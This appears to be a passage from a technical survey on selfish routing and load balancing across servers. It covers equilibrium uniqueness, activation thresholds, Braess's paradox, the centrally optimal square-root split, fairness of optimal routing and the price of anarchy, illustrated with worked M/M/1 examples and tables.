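Neither proof requires convex latencies. For example, if two servers have the concave latencies √x and 2√x and total traffic is 5, the equilibrium loads are 4 and 1, which give both servers a latency of 2. By either proof, no other split is an equilibrium.

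Convex latency is useful in two related problems. It makes the planner's objective, total delay, convex, as *Transportation Network Analysis* notes. *From Altruism to Non-Cooperation in Routing Games* (2008) also assumes it, among other things, to prove uniqueness on parallel links when each user controls a large flow. M/M/1 latency is both convex and increasing, so we cannot tell from the running example which property makes the equilibrium unique.

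### Latency that depends on more than the load

Both proofs assume that a server's latency depends only on its own load. This can be false when servers take jobs in order of arrival and users have jobs of different sizes. Suppose two identical servers receive 20 small jobs per minute, which take 1 second each, and 6 large ones, which take 2 seconds each. Because the servers are identical, users only compare waiting times.

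If all small jobs go to one server and all large jobs to the other, the average wait is 0.25 s at both servers, and nobody gains by moving. If each server gets half of each kind, the average wait is again 0.25 s at both. The loads are 20 and 6 jobs per minute in the first equilibrium and 13 and 13 in the second.

This ambiguity is milder under processor sharing. Altman and colleagues show that the amount of work each server receives is the same in every equilibrium, though the mix of large and small jobs can differ.

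Milchtaich (2005) notes in *Topological Conditions for Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Networks* that equilibrium flows need not be unique when users differ in how much a given load slows them down. *The uniqueness property for networks with several origin-destination pairs* (2012) constructs examples on ring-shaped networks, where users can travel in either direction. Some rings have two equilibrium flows even when latencies increase linearly with load.

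With parallel servers, the equilibrium loads are unique as long as each type of user has a latency that strictly increases with a server's total load. Suppose there were two equilibria with different loads, one on Monday and one on Tuesday. Some servers are busier on Monday. As a group they carry more traffic that day, so at least one type of user sends more traffic to the group on Monday than on Tuesday. Some users of this type are therefore at a server A in the group on Monday, and some are at a server B outside it on Tuesday. Because B is outside the group, it is at least as busy on Tuesday as on Monday.

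On Monday, A must be at least as quick as B for this type, or the type's users at A would leave. By Tuesday A has become quicker and B has not, so this type's users at B would gain by moving to A. Tuesday's split is therefore not an equilibrium. The argument fails in a larger network because different routes can share links.

### Users who cannot be divided

With a few users who must each pick a single server, there can be more than one equilibrium even if latency strictly increases with load. For example, if three equal users choose between two identical servers, two users go to one server and one goes to the other, and either server can be the crowded one.

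Altman and Touati (2015), in *Load Balancing Congestion Games and their Asymptotic Behavior*, found several equilibria in a model of two computing centres that can forward connections to each other. Their game has a convex potential for any number of players, but connections come in whole numbers, so the potential can have several local minima among the allowed points, with no allowed point between them. In the limit as the number of players grows, the game has a single equilibrium. The equilibrium is also unique, under suitable conditions, when there are a few large users who can split their traffic.

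### Unique loads, many possible choices

Only the loads are unique at equilibrium. Different combinations of users' choices can produce the same loads, especially in large road networks. *Transportation Network Analysis* reports that in a model of the Chicago region, more than 93 million paths tie for the shortest travel time at equilibrium. Even with the flow on every road fixed, the assignment of drivers to paths has more than 90 million degrees of freedom.

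Transport planners sometimes need to know who uses which road, so they have to choose among these assignments. One approach is to pick the most likely one, which is the assignment that drivers choosing independently could produce in the greatest number of ways. In the textbook's example, 40 vehicles make one journey and 120 make another. Both groups can use either of two links, which carry 40 and 120 vehicles at equilibrium. All 40 vehicles in the first group could take one link and all 120 in the second group the other. But both links take equally long, so it would be strange for the two groups to behave so differently. In the most likely assignment, a quarter of each group takes the link that carries 40 vehicles, and the rest take the other.

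The textbook proves that this *proportionality* always holds in the most likely assignment. In the Chicago model, proportionality reduces the free numbers from more than 90 million to 91. For the three servers at λ = 8, it implies that any large group of users sends 13/16 of its jobs to the fast server and 3/16 to the middle one, which are the probabilities in the symmetric Nash equilibrium.

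## Activation thresholds: when slower servers start to receive traffic

When total traffic is 4 jobs per second, every user in the running example chooses the fast server. At 8, users also send 1.5 jobs per second to the middle server. Users start using an idle server once the common latency W exceeds its unloaded latency. W rises continuously with total traffic, so it passes each server's unloaded latency only once, at a level of total traffic called the server's *activation threshold*.

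### The formula for M/M/1 servers

Number the servers from fastest to slowest. Server m has an unloaded latency of 1/μ_m. When W reaches that value, every faster server has a spare capacity of 1/W = μ_m, so server j carries a load of μ_j − μ_m. These loads add up to the threshold:

λ_m = (μ₁ − μ_m) + … + (μ_{m−1} − μ_m) = (μ₁ + … + μ_{m−1}) − (m − 1)μ_m

The middle server therefore starts to receive traffic when the total arrival rate exceeds 9 − 4 = 5 jobs per second, and the slow server when it exceeds 13 − 2 × 1 = 11. Haviv and Roughgarden derive the same formula and show that a central planner would open each server at the same traffic level or a lower one.

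| Total traffic | Fast server | Middle server | Slow server | Common latency (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 11 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 8.33 | 3.33 | 0.33 | 1.50 |
| 13 | 8.67 | 3.67 | 0.67 | 3.00 |

A slower server always starts to receive traffic before the faster ones reach capacity. The slow server's threshold is λ = 11, when the fast and middle servers could each handle one more job per second. Even if its rate were only 0.1, its threshold would be 12.8, just below the other two servers' combined capacity of 13. If users are in equilibrium, an operator who finds a single job at the slow server can infer that total traffic is above 11 and that jobs take more than a second on average.

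Upgrading one server can change the thresholds of others. If the fast server's rate rises by 1 job per second, the thresholds of the middle and slow servers both rise by 1. If the middle server's rate rises from 4 to 5, its own threshold falls from 5 to 4 and the slow server's rises from 11 to 12. Speeding up the slow server from 1 to 2 lowers its threshold from 11 to 9, because each of the two faster servers now has to carry 1 job per second less before the slow server becomes attractive. Equally fast servers have the same threshold, and if all servers are equally fast, all of them are active at any traffic level.

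The values 5 and 11 depend on the M/M/1 latency formula. If servers take jobs in order of arrival, the thresholds change with the coefficient of variation c of the service times:

| Job sizes | Middle server opens at | Slow server opens at |
|---|---|---|
| Identical (c = 0) | 6.43 | 11.90 |
| Exponential (c = 1) | 5 | 11 |
| Very uneven (c = 2) | 3 | 9.04 |

Uneven job sizes make the fast server's queue longer, so users turn to the slower servers sooner.

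### A kink in the latency curve

All active M/M/1 servers have the same spare capacity, so each receives an equal part of any additional traffic. The fast server takes all of it up to λ = 5, half of it between 5 and 11, and a third of it after that. The middle server takes the other half between 5 and 11, although it is less than half as fast. The fast server's load keeps growing, but its share of the total falls from 100% at λ = 5 to 73% at λ = 11, and approaches 64%, its share of the total capacity, as λ approaches 14.

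W does not jump at a threshold. At λ = 5, the formula for one active server gives 1/(9 − 5) = 0.25 s, and the formula for two gives 2/(13 − 5) = 0.25 s. The slope does change. With k active servers of combined rate S, W = k/(S − λ), and the slope of this curve is

k/(S − λ)² = W²/k

When server m starts to receive traffic, W does not jump but k rises from m − 1 to m, so the slope of W against λ is multiplied by (m − 1)/m. At λ = 5 the slope falls by half, from 0.0625 to 0.031 seconds for each additional job per second. At λ = 11 it falls by a third, from 0.5 to 0.33.

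Between thresholds the slope of the latency curve increases, for example from 0.031 just above λ = 5 to 0.5 just below λ = 11. The kink at λ = 11 looks small, but the slow server activated there lowers latency more and more as λ increases. Without that server, latency would be 2 s instead of 1.5 s at λ = 12, and 20 s instead of 2.7 s at λ = 12.9.

Halving at the second server and a drop of a third at the third are special to M/M/1. For other latency functions, suppose W rises by a tiny amount. Server i then takes on that amount divided by ℓ_i′(x_i), the slope of its own latency curve, so the slope of W is

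1 / [1/ℓ₁′(x₁) + 1/ℓ₂′(x₂) + …]

where the sum runs over the active servers. A server that opens adds a term to the sum, so the slope of W usually falls. It need not. Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini (2023), in *Phase Transitions of the Price-of-Anarchy Function in Multi-Commodity Routing Games*, give an example with two roads. The first road's travel time rises to 1 and is momentarily flat there, at a load of 1, before it rises again. The second takes 1 + x², so drivers start to use it at exactly that point. The common travel time has a slope of zero just before the second road opens and just after, and there is no kink.

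### Distance can matter more than capacity

Servers without travel delay open in order of speed, fastest first. Kishor and Niyogi prove that when a few dispatchers control the traffic, the servers in use are also always the fastest ones. Travel delay can change the order for individual users, because they compare unloaded latencies, which include the time to reach a server and get an answer back.

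Suppose a server of rate 4 is next door, and a server of rate 100 is far enough away to add 0.3 s to every job. A lone job takes 0.25 s at the near server and 0.3 + 0.01 = 0.31 s at the far one. Users start with the near server, although it has a twenty-fifth of the capacity. They turn to the far one when

1/(4 − x) = 0.31

which happens at a load of about 0.77 jobs per second.

Above this threshold, 99.9% of additional traffic goes to the far server, because its latency hardly rises with load while the near server's rises steeply. The slope of W falls almost a thousandfold at the threshold. At 50 jobs per second, the near server carries about 0.87 jobs per second and the far one 49.13, and jobs take 0.32 s at both.

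If the travel delay were 0.2 s instead of 0.3 s, the far server would receive traffic first. A lone job would take 0.21 s there, and the nearby server would receive no traffic until the load reached 80 jobs per second, when the far server's latency would be 0.25 s. The order reverses at a travel delay of 0.24 s.

Edge computing operators face the same trade-off when they put small groups of servers close to users instead of keeping them all in one distant data centre. *The Hidden cost of the Edge* (2021) compares k small sites with a data centre in which k servers share one queue. The small sites are slower overall when their extra queueing time exceeds the network time they save. A shared queue gets shorter as k grows, so with many sites, the utilisation at which the sites become slower depends only on the network time saved.

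The order can also change when waiting costs differ between servers. In the model of *Individual versus Social Optimization in the Allocation of Customers to Alternative Servers*, each server has its own waiting cost per second, h, and users first choose the server with the lowest h/μ. If h is 3 at a server of rate 9 and 1 at a server of rate 4, h/μ is 0.33 at the faster server and 0.25 at the slower one. Users then start with the slower server and begin using the faster one when the arrival rate at the slower one reaches 1.

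### Parallel servers never drop out

Once a server on parallel routes starts to receive traffic, it stays in use at every higher traffic level. This follows from the uniqueness proof. When latencies increase with load, W determines each server's load, and a higher W never lowers that load. More traffic raises W, so it cannot reduce the load on any server. So n parallel servers have at most n − 1 thresholds above zero.

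Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini (2023), in *Monotonicity of Equilibria in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, prove that this also holds when different groups of users have access to different servers, for example because some data may not leave a country. The proof is similar to the comparison of Monday's and Tuesday's loads. If extra traffic made some servers lose load, some users would have switched from a server that was at least as fast as before to one that had become slower. If some latencies are flat, the equilibrium loads may not be unique, but one can still choose an equilibrium for each traffic level so that no server's load falls as traffic grows.

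With several groups, a threshold can depend on how traffic is divided among them as well as on the total. In an example from the same paper, three servers have latencies of 1 + x, x and 2 + x. Group A may use the first two servers, and group B the last two. If A sends between 1 and 3 units of traffic, it spreads over both its servers, and the third server opens when total traffic reaches 3. If A sends less than 1, all its traffic may stay on the first server. B then has the second server to itself and opens the third when B's own traffic reaches 2.

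### Routes that users abandon

In a general network, routes can share links, so a route's travel time can depend on traffic that takes other routes. An increase in total traffic can then empty a route. Verbree and Cherukuri (2023), in *Wardrop equilibrium and Braess's paradox for varying demand*, work through the classic example, the Wheatstone network, which has a start, an end and two junctions, A and B. The links from the start to A and from B to the end each have a travel time equal to their load. The links from A to the end and from the start to B always take 1, and the link from A to B takes no time. Drivers can go through A only, through B only, or through A and then B.

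| Total traffic λ | Through A only | Through B only | Zigzag | Journey time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 0 | 0 | λ | 2λ |
| 1 to 2 | λ − 1 | λ − 1 | 2 − λ | 2 |
| Above 2 | λ/2 | λ/2 | 0 | 1 + λ/2 |

The zigzag route uses both links that slow down with traffic, while each of the other routes uses only one. At low traffic those two links take almost no time, so every driver takes the zigzag route. When λ is above 2, the load on each of those links is above 1 even if nobody takes the zigzag route, so a driver at A prefers the link that always takes 1, and nobody uses the connecting link.

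The slope of the journey time falls from 2 to 0 when the two outer routes open, and rises from 0 to 1/2 when the zigzag route empties. Verbree and Cherukuri prove that, with linear latencies, an increase in slope at any such point means that Braess's paradox occurs, so removing a route shortens everyone's journey at some traffic level. Here, closing the connecting link at λ = 1.5 would cut the journey from 2 to 1.75. They also prove that a route that causes the paradox is useful at some lower traffic level. At λ = 0.5, the connecting link shortens the journey from 1.25 to 1.

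O'Hare and colleagues conjectured in 2016 that the slope of total delay always falls when the set of quickest routes grows and rises when it shrinks. In their paper on phase transitions, Cominetti and colleagues prove a version of this when all groups' traffic grows in the same proportion, though for general latencies the slope may also stay the same. If only one group grows, the conjecture can fail. For example, suppose 1 driver goes from town a to town b, 100 go from b to c, and t go from a to c. The roads from a to b and from b to c each take as many minutes as they have drivers, and the direct road from a to c takes 90 minutes plus one for each driver. At t = 11, both the direct road and the route through b take 101 minutes. Beyond that point, a third of additional drivers from a to c go through b and delay the 100 drivers going from b to c. The slope of total delay therefore rises from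 112 to 142 minutes per additional driver when the route through b comes into use.

### How many break points a network can have

A *break point* is a traffic level at which the set of quickest routes changes, and an activation threshold is the simplest kind. In their earlier study of how the price of anarchy varies with demand, Cominetti and colleagues consider networks with affine latencies (a constant plus a multiple of the load). They prove that the number of break points is finite, that loads and journey times vary linearly with traffic between one break point and the next, and that the cost ratio can peak only at break points.

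Suppose the same set of routes is quickest at two traffic levels. Averaging the two equilibria gives a split for the level halfway between. Affine latencies average in the same way as loads, so the same routes are still quickest and the averaged split is an equilibrium. The same holds for any weighted average of the two, so each set of routes is the quickest set over at most one unbroken range of traffic levels. Since a network has finitely many sets of routes, there are finitely many such ranges.

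The number of break points is finite, but in a network with n routes it can be of the order of 2^(n/2). Replacing the connecting link of a Wheatstone network with another Wheatstone network, and repeating this inside each new network, produces such a case. With one replacement there are five routes and six break points, at λ = 1, 2, 4, 8, 9 and 14. Below λ = 4, all traffic goes through the inner network, whose own zigzag route empties at λ = 2. At λ = 4, the two outer routes open. Their traffic then grows faster than the total, so traffic through the inner network falls. By λ = 8 it is back down to 2, and drivers start using the inner zigzag route again. At λ = 14 the inner network is empty. Traffic through the inner network passes each of that network's break points twice, once while rising and once while falling, so each further layer of nesting more than doubles the number of break points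 while adding only two routes.

A single route can thus close and reopen even with affine latencies, though the full set of quickest routes never repeats. In a network that can be built from single links by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side, the set of quickest routes only grows with traffic, so no route closes, and there are no more break points than links. One example is a system in which each job picks one of several web servers and then one of several databases. The Wheatstone network cannot be built this way.

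With latencies that are not affine, even the full set of used routes can repeat as traffic grows. In the Wheatstone network, suppose the two links with constant latency 1 keep that latency only up to a load of 2, then rise quickly and smoothly to 4 by a load of 2.1 and stay there. The zigzag route still empties at λ = 2, but shortly after λ = 4 the two links become slow enough that drivers use it again. It empties a second time at λ = 8, and above that drivers use the same two routes as between λ = 2 and λ = 4. With infinitely many such steps in the latency function, the network can switch back and forth infinitely often. If the steps are small enough, all these break points can lie below some finite traffic level.

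## The centrally optimal split and the delay users impose on others

Selfish users leave the middle server empty until total traffic reaches 5 jobs per second, and the slow server until it reaches 11. A central planner who wanted the shortest average latency would use both servers sooner. Like the users, the planner knows the service rates and the total traffic but cannot see the queues, and chooses only the load on each server. The planner's problem is to minimise the total delay

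D(x) = x₁ℓ₁(x₁) + x₂ℓ₂(x₂) + x₃ℓ₃(x₃)

with loads that add up to λ and stay below the service rates. The average latency is D/λ, so the same split minimises both. By Little's law, D is also the average number of jobs in the system. For an M/M/1 server, each term is x/(μ − x).

Combe and Boxma (1994), in *Optimization of static traffic allocation policies*, name Buzen and Chen among the first to study this problem. The resulting split is optimal only among random splits. Even without seeing the queues, a planner can do better by assigning jobs in a fixed repeating pattern, because arrivals at each server are then more regular. With two identical servers of rate 1 and total traffic of 1, the latency is 2 s if each job picks a server at random and 1.62 s if the jobs alternate. Combe and Boxma describe finding the best pattern for unequal servers as an unsolved problem. Knowing the job sizes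 can also help when servers take jobs in order of arrival. With identical servers, the best rule then gives each server its own range of sizes, so that short jobs don't wait behind long ones. Altman and colleagues show that a planner gains nothing from knowing the sizes if the servers share their time among jobs.

### Marginal cost

Suppose the load on a server rises from x by a small amount ε. The new jobs have latency ℓ(x), which adds ε × ℓ(x) to the total delay. They also lengthen the latency of the x jobs per second already going there by ε × ℓ′(x), where ℓ′ is the slope of the latency curve, and this adds ε × xℓ′(x). The increase in total delay per unit of new load is the server's *marginal cost*:

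m(x) = ℓ(x) + xℓ′(x)

The first term is the new user's own delay. The second is the delay that the user imposes on everyone else, and a selfish user ignores it. For an M/M/1 server the slope is 1/(μ − x)², so

m(x) = 1/(μ − x) + x/(μ − x)² = μ/(μ − x)²

At the equilibrium for λ = 8, a job takes equally long at the fast and middle servers, but it delays other users by a total of 1.04 s at the fast server and 0.24 s at the middle one. A user who sent one job to the middle server instead of the fast one would reduce the others' total delay by 0.8 s without making their own job take longer.

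The delay that users ignore is easy to calculate if each new job takes over the server at once and the interrupted job resumes later. A new job then delays only the N jobs already present. It puts 1/μ seconds of work ahead of them, and more jobs arrive and go ahead of them while the server does that work, so each of the N jobs finishes 1/(μ − x) later on average. Since N averages x/(μ − x), the total is x/(μ − x)², the second term of the marginal cost. If the server takes jobs in order of arrival, the new job delays later jobs instead, but the total is the same. *Individual versus Social Optimization in the Allocation of Customers to Alternative Servers* uses the interrupting order of service to confirm that users depart from the optimum because they ignore the inconvenience they cause.

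Moving a little traffic ε from server i to server j changes the total delay by ε times m_j − m_i. If the split is optimal, no such move can lower the total, so two conditions hold:

1. All active servers have the same marginal cost, M.
2. Every idle server has an unloaded latency of at least M.

The second condition uses unloaded latency because the first job at an empty server delays nobody else, so its marginal cost is just its own latency. These are the equilibrium conditions with marginal cost in place of latency. When xℓ(x) is convex, an optimal split is therefore an equilibrium for a different set of latency functions. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) credits this observation to Beckmann and colleagues.

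A router can therefore reach the optimum by comparing marginal costs instead of the latencies a selfish user would compare. *Load Balancing with Network Latencies via Distributed Gradient Descent* (Balseiro, Mirrokni and Wydrowski, 2025) proposes such a router for requests to large language models. Each of several entry points keeps its own probabilities for sending requests to distant data centres. It estimates each data centre's marginal cost from the number of requests there, adds the travel time, and gradually shifts probability to the data centres with the lowest totals. For an M/M/1 server with an average of N jobs present, the estimated marginal cost would be (N + 1)²/μ, whereas the latency is (N + 1)/μ.

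The entry points do not coordinate or need to know the total traffic. If their probabilities settle, they settle at the optimal split. The model treats requests as a fluid, so it leaves out random queueing. In simulations with large network delays, the method did much better than routing by latency or by the number of requests present. It can oscillate if the entry points adjust their probabilities too quickly, because they act on old information.

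### The square-root rule

Setting μ_i/(μ_i − x_i)² equal to M for every active server gives

μ_i − x_i = √μ_i / √M

The planner therefore shares spare capacity in proportion to the square roots of the service rates. If the active servers have a combined rate of S and their square roots add up to R, then

x_i = μ_i − √μ_i × (S − λ)/R

At λ = 8, the fast and middle servers have 5 jobs per second of spare capacity between them. The planner divides it in proportion to the square roots of their speeds, 9 and 4, which leaves 3 at the fast server and 2 at the middle one, so the loads are 6 and 2. This division of spare capacity lies between the equal one that selfish users produce and one in proportion to speed. It lowers the average latency from 0.4 s under selfish routing to 0.375 s.

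One can prove the rule without calculus. Write d_i for the spare capacity of server i. The average number of jobs there is x_i/d_i = μ_i/d_i − 1, so with k active servers the planner has to minimise the sum of the μ_i/d_i while the d_i add up to S − λ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that

(μ₁/d₁ + … + μ_k/d_k) × (d₁ + … + d_k) ≥ (√μ₁ + … + √μ_k)²

with equality only if the d_i are proportional to the √μ_i. The smallest possible total delay is therefore

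R²/(S − λ) − k

At λ = 8 this is 25/5 − 2 = 3, and dividing by 8 gives a mean delay of 0.375 s again. Haviv and Roughgarden point out that the optimal total delay, unlike the delay at equilibrium, depends on how the capacity is divided among the active servers, because its formula includes the square roots of their individual capacities.

Under the rule, latency is inversely proportional to √μ. Whenever both servers are active, a job at the fast server takes two thirds as long as one at the middle server, regardless of traffic. The faster servers are also busier. *Optimal balancing of I/O requests to disks*, an early study of disk drives of unequal speed, also concluded that faster devices should have higher utilisation and that fewer types of device should be in use when traffic is low.

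### Convexity and the unique optimum

The equilibrium is unique when latency rises with load. The optimal split is unique when the marginal cost, the derivative of xℓ(x), rises with load, which is the same as xℓ(x) being strictly convex. This holds for M/M/1 servers, whose marginal cost μ/(μ − x)² rises up to capacity. Latency itself need not be convex. For example, ℓ(x) = √x is concave, but xℓ(x) = x√x is convex.

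Rising latency does not guarantee a unique optimal split. Suppose two identical servers each have a latency of 1 + 2x up to a load of 1 and 3 + (x − 1)/10 beyond it. Latency always rises with load, so users who send 3 jobs per second in total have only one equilibrium, with 1.5 at each server and a latency of 3.05. The marginal cost, however, drops from 5 to 3.1 as the load passes 1, because additional jobs then hardly slow the others. The planner minimizes average latency, at about 2.95, with loads of about 2.4 and 0.6, and swapping the servers gives a second optimum.

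The even split in this example also meets the condition of equal marginal costs, and any small shift away from it increases the total delay. A planner who improved the split by small steps could get stuck there. Combe and Boxma warn that several local minima may exist when the terms of the total delay are not convex.

### The planner's thresholds

The planner starts to use server m when the common marginal cost M reaches 1/μ_m. By the square-root rule, each faster server j then has a spare capacity of √(μ_jμ_m), so its load is μ_j − √(μ_jμ_m). Adding up the loads gives the planner's activation threshold:

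(μ₁ + … + μ_{m−1}) − √μ_m × (√μ₁ + … + √μ_{m−1})

For the middle server this is 9 − 2 × 3 = 3 jobs per second, and for the slow server it is 13 − 1 × 5 = 8. Selfish users start using server m only when the spare capacity of each faster server has fallen to μ_m, whereas the planner starts using it when each faster server j still has spare capacity √(μ_jμ_m), which is larger than μ_m.

If latency strictly increases with load, the planner never uses fewer servers than selfish users do. Suppose the planner left idle a server that selfish users would use. Its unloaded latency would be at least M, the marginal cost on the servers the planner uses, or the planner would use it too. It would also be below the equilibrium latency W, or the users would avoid it. So M would be below W. Since marginal cost is never below latency, every server the planner uses would have a latency of at most M, and therefore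 a smaller load than at equilibrium. The planner would then route less traffic in total than the users, which is impossible because both must route λ.

The gap between the thresholds does not depend on exponential service times either. If servers take jobs in order of arrival, the thresholds are:

| Job sizes | Middle server: planner | Middle server: users | Slow server: planner | Slow server: users |
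|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical (c = 0) | 4.19 | 6.43 | 9.31 | 11.90 |
| Exponential (c = 1) | 3 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Very uneven (c = 2) | 1.65 | 3 | 5.91 | 9.04 |

A fixed travel delay adds the same amount to latency and marginal cost because it does not depend on load. In the earlier example of a nearby server of rate 4 and a server of rate 100 that is 0.3 s away, users start using the distant server when the total arrival rate reaches 0.77 jobs per second, whereas the planner would start using it at 0.41.

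Combe and Boxma also consider a planner who minimises only the time that jobs spend waiting to start, so a slow server's longer running time does not count. An empty server has no waiting time, so the first few jobs sent there add almost nothing to the total. This planner would therefore use every server, even the slow one, at every traffic level.

### The two splits compared

The table shows the loads and latencies at the fast, middle and slow servers, in that order.

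| Total traffic | Split | Loads (jobs per second) | Latencies (seconds) | Average latency (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Selfish | 5, 0, 0 | 0.25, none, none | 0.25 |
| 5 | Optimal | 4.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.21, 0.31, none | 0.225 |
| 8 | Selfish | 6.5, 1.5, 0 | 0.40, 0.40, none | 0.40 |
| 8 | Optimal | 6, 2, 0 | 0.33, 0.50, none | 0.375 |
| 11 | Selfish | 8, 3, 0 | 1, 1, none | 1.00 |
| 11 | Optimal | 7.5, 3, 0.5 | 0.67, 1, 2 | 0.82 |
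| 13 | Selfish | 8.67, 3.67, 0.67 | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 |
| 13 | Optimal | 8.5, 3.67, 0.83 | 2, 3, 6 | 2.54 |

Small changes in load can greatly change latency when traffic is heavy. At λ = 13, the two splits differ by only a sixth of a job per second, about 1.3% of the traffic. Moving that amount from the fast server to the slow one cuts the average latency by 15%, because it raises the fast server's spare capacity from a third of a job per second to a half.

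Haviv and Roughgarden identify two faults in the equilibrium: users overload the faster servers and leave useful slower servers idle. In the example, each fault appears alone at some traffic levels. At λ = 5, selfish users use only one server, so the whole loss comes from leaving the middle server idle. At λ = 13, both selfish users and the planner use all three servers, and the whole loss comes from overloading the fast one. Overloading the fast server also causes the whole loss at λ = 8, where the planner is just about to open the slow server.

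Both faults are present at λ = 11. The system holds 11 jobs on average at equilibrium and 9 under the optimal split. If the planner could use only the fast and middle servers, the best loads would be 7.8 and 3.2, and the system would hold 10.5 jobs on average. Rebalancing these two servers therefore removes only a quarter of the excess, and also using the slow server removes the rest.

The slow server matters so much because an extra job adds the least total delay there. At the equilibrium for λ = 11, one more job adds 9 s to the total delay at the fast server, 4 s at the middle one and 1 s at the slow one. Each figure includes the job's own delay, which is 1 s at any of the servers. A user who chooses the fast server therefore adds 8 s to the other users' total delay without shortening their own.

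At the optimal split, one more job adds 4 s wherever it goes:

| Server | The job's own latency (seconds) | Delay to others (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.67 | 3.33 |
| Middle | 1 | 3 |
| Slow | 2 | 2 |

Selfish users would not stay at this split. Anyone at the slow server could save 1.33 s per job by moving to the fast one. The first move adds as much delay for the others as it saves the mover, and each further move adds more than it saves. Users would keep moving until the slow server was empty, unless someone charged them for the delay they cause others.

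### Is the optimal split fair?

Some users do worse under the optimal split than at equilibrium. At λ = 11, every job takes 1 s at equilibrium. Under the optimal split, about 68% of jobs go to the fast server and take 0.67 s, 27% go to the middle server and still take 1 s, and 5% go to the slow server and take 2 s. For any λ above 11, jobs at the slow server take exactly twice as long under the optimal split as at equilibrium.

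The sacrifice can look hard to justify when the overall gain is small. Roughgarden's *How Unfair is Optimal Routing?* gives an example in which one unit of traffic chooses between two roads. The first always takes just under 2, say 1.9, and the second takes a time equal to its load. At equilibrium everyone takes the second road, which then takes 1. The planner sends 5% of drivers, whom Roughgarden calls martyrs, to the first road. Their travel time nearly doubles, the others save 0.05, and the average falls by only a quarter of one percent.

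Roughgarden also proves a limit on this harm. No route in the optimal split takes longer than the equilibrium latency times the largest ratio of marginal cost to latency. This ratio is at most 2 for linear latencies and p + 1 for polynomials of degree p with no negative coefficients. For an M/M/1 server it is μ/(μ − x), which grows without bound as the arrival rate x approaches the service rate μ, so the theorem gives no limit for these queues.

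The optimal split can raise a server's latency above its equilibrium value by an arbitrarily large factor. When the optimal split and the equilibrium use the same servers, a server's latency under the optimal split, divided by its latency at equilibrium, equals the average √μ of the active servers divided by that server's own √μ. For the slow server this ratio is 2/1. If its rate were 0.01 instead of 1, the ratio would be 17, though fewer than one job in a thousand would go there.

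The usual reply is that the optimal split concerns averages. If the planner picks a server at random for each job, with the same odds for every job, the expected time per job before the draw is 0.82 s, compared with 1 s at equilibrium. Every user is therefore better off in expectation, even those whose jobs end up at the slow server.

Su, Alanqary and colleagues (2026), in *Average Unfairness in Routing Games*, separate the view before the draw from the view after it. They compare three measures of unfairness, which have these values at λ = 11:

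- **Loaded unfairness** is the latency of the slowest route in use divided by that of the fastest, here 2/0.67 = 3.
- **User equilibrium unfairness** is the latency of the slowest route in use divided by the equilibrium latency, here 2/1 = 2.
- **Average unfairness** is the average latency divided by that of the fastest route in use, here 0.82/0.67 = 1.23.

Average unfairness is below loaded unfairness unless all the routes in use take equally long, but its worst-case limit is no lower. Su and colleagues prove that, over any class of latency functions that includes the constants and for which xℓ(x) is convex, all three measures have the same upper limit for optimal splits, which is the ratio in Roughgarden's theorem.

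The reply is more convincing for users who send many jobs. If a user sends 100 jobs at λ = 11 and the planner draws a server for each independently, the average latency of the servers drawn has a mean of 0.82 s and a standard deviation of 0.03 s, so almost no user would do worse overall than the 1 s of the equilibrium. A planner can also reduce the differences between users deliberately. *Fairness and Optimality in Routing* (Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues, 2025) studies users who each have w units of traffic, such as a fleet of trucks. Its algorithm assigns routes in turn, from best to worst, which keeps the guarantee on total cost and cuts the worst-case ratio between two users' average costs by roughly a factor of w.

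An average delay means little to a user who sends only one job, or whose one slow job misses a deadline. The argument also fails if the planner always sends the same people, such as customers on a cheaper plan, to the slow server. The total delay would be the same, but their long waits would never even out.

A planner can also limit the unfairness directly and accept a slightly longer average latency. At λ = 11, suppose the planner requires the mean latency at every server to be at most twice that at the fastest server. The best loads are then about 7.66, 3.01 and 0.33, with latencies of 0.75 s, 1.01 s and 1.49 s. The average is 0.84 s, so the planner keeps most of the gain over the equilibrium.

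Su and colleagues prove that on parallel routes, a limit on average unfairness allows a lower total delay than the same limit on loaded unfairness, unless the limit on loaded unfairness already permits the optimal split. The proof does not apply to road networks in general, but in their simulations of four such networks, the result held at all but one of the points they tested. With three servers at λ = 11, a limit of 2 on average unfairness would have no effect, because the optimal split has an average unfairness of 1.23.

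## How much selfish routing costs

At 11 jobs per second, jobs take 1 s on average at the selfish equilibrium and 0.82 s under the optimal split. The *cost ratio* is the first time divided by the second, which is 11/9 here, or about 1.22. Jobs therefore take about 22% longer on average under selfish routing. A cost ratio of 1 would mean that the two average times were equal.

The cost ratio depends on the server rates and the traffic level. In an example from Kishor and Niyogi, two servers process 8.5 and 0.6 jobs per second, and 6.5 jobs arrive per second. The loss from selfish routing is only 0.4%, because the planner sends few jobs to the slow server and selfish users send none. If arrivals at the same servers rise to 7.9 jobs per second, the loss for small users is 41%.

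The *price of anarchy* is the largest cost ratio over a class of cases, such as all sets of three servers at all traffic levels. In 1999, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed measuring selfish behaviour by this worst case, and Papadimitriou coined the name in 2001. Authors now also use the name for the ratio in a single case. Roughgarden (2002), in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*, means the worst case over a class. Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2017), in *When is selfish routing bad?*, mean the ratio for one network at one traffic level, so they can study how it changes as traffic grows. Doncel and colleagues define a quantity between these two, the *inefficiency*, as the largest cost ratio that a fixed set of servers reaches at any traffic level.

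### Two roads and the bound of 4/3

The standard example goes back to the economist A. C. Pigou in 1920. One unit of traffic chooses between two roads. The first always takes 1 hour, and the second takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. At equilibrium everyone takes the second road, which then also takes 1 hour. A planner would send half the drivers down each road. Those on the second road would then take 30 minutes and the others would still take an hour, so nobody would be worse off. The average time would fall to 3/4 of an hour, so the ratio of the equilibrium average to the planner's average is 4/3.

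Roughgarden and Tardos proved that no network with affine latencies has a higher ratio. For parallel roads with latencies a_i x + b_i, the proof compares the equilibrium with a split that has half as much traffic on every road. If W is the equilibrium latency, the total delay is Wλ.

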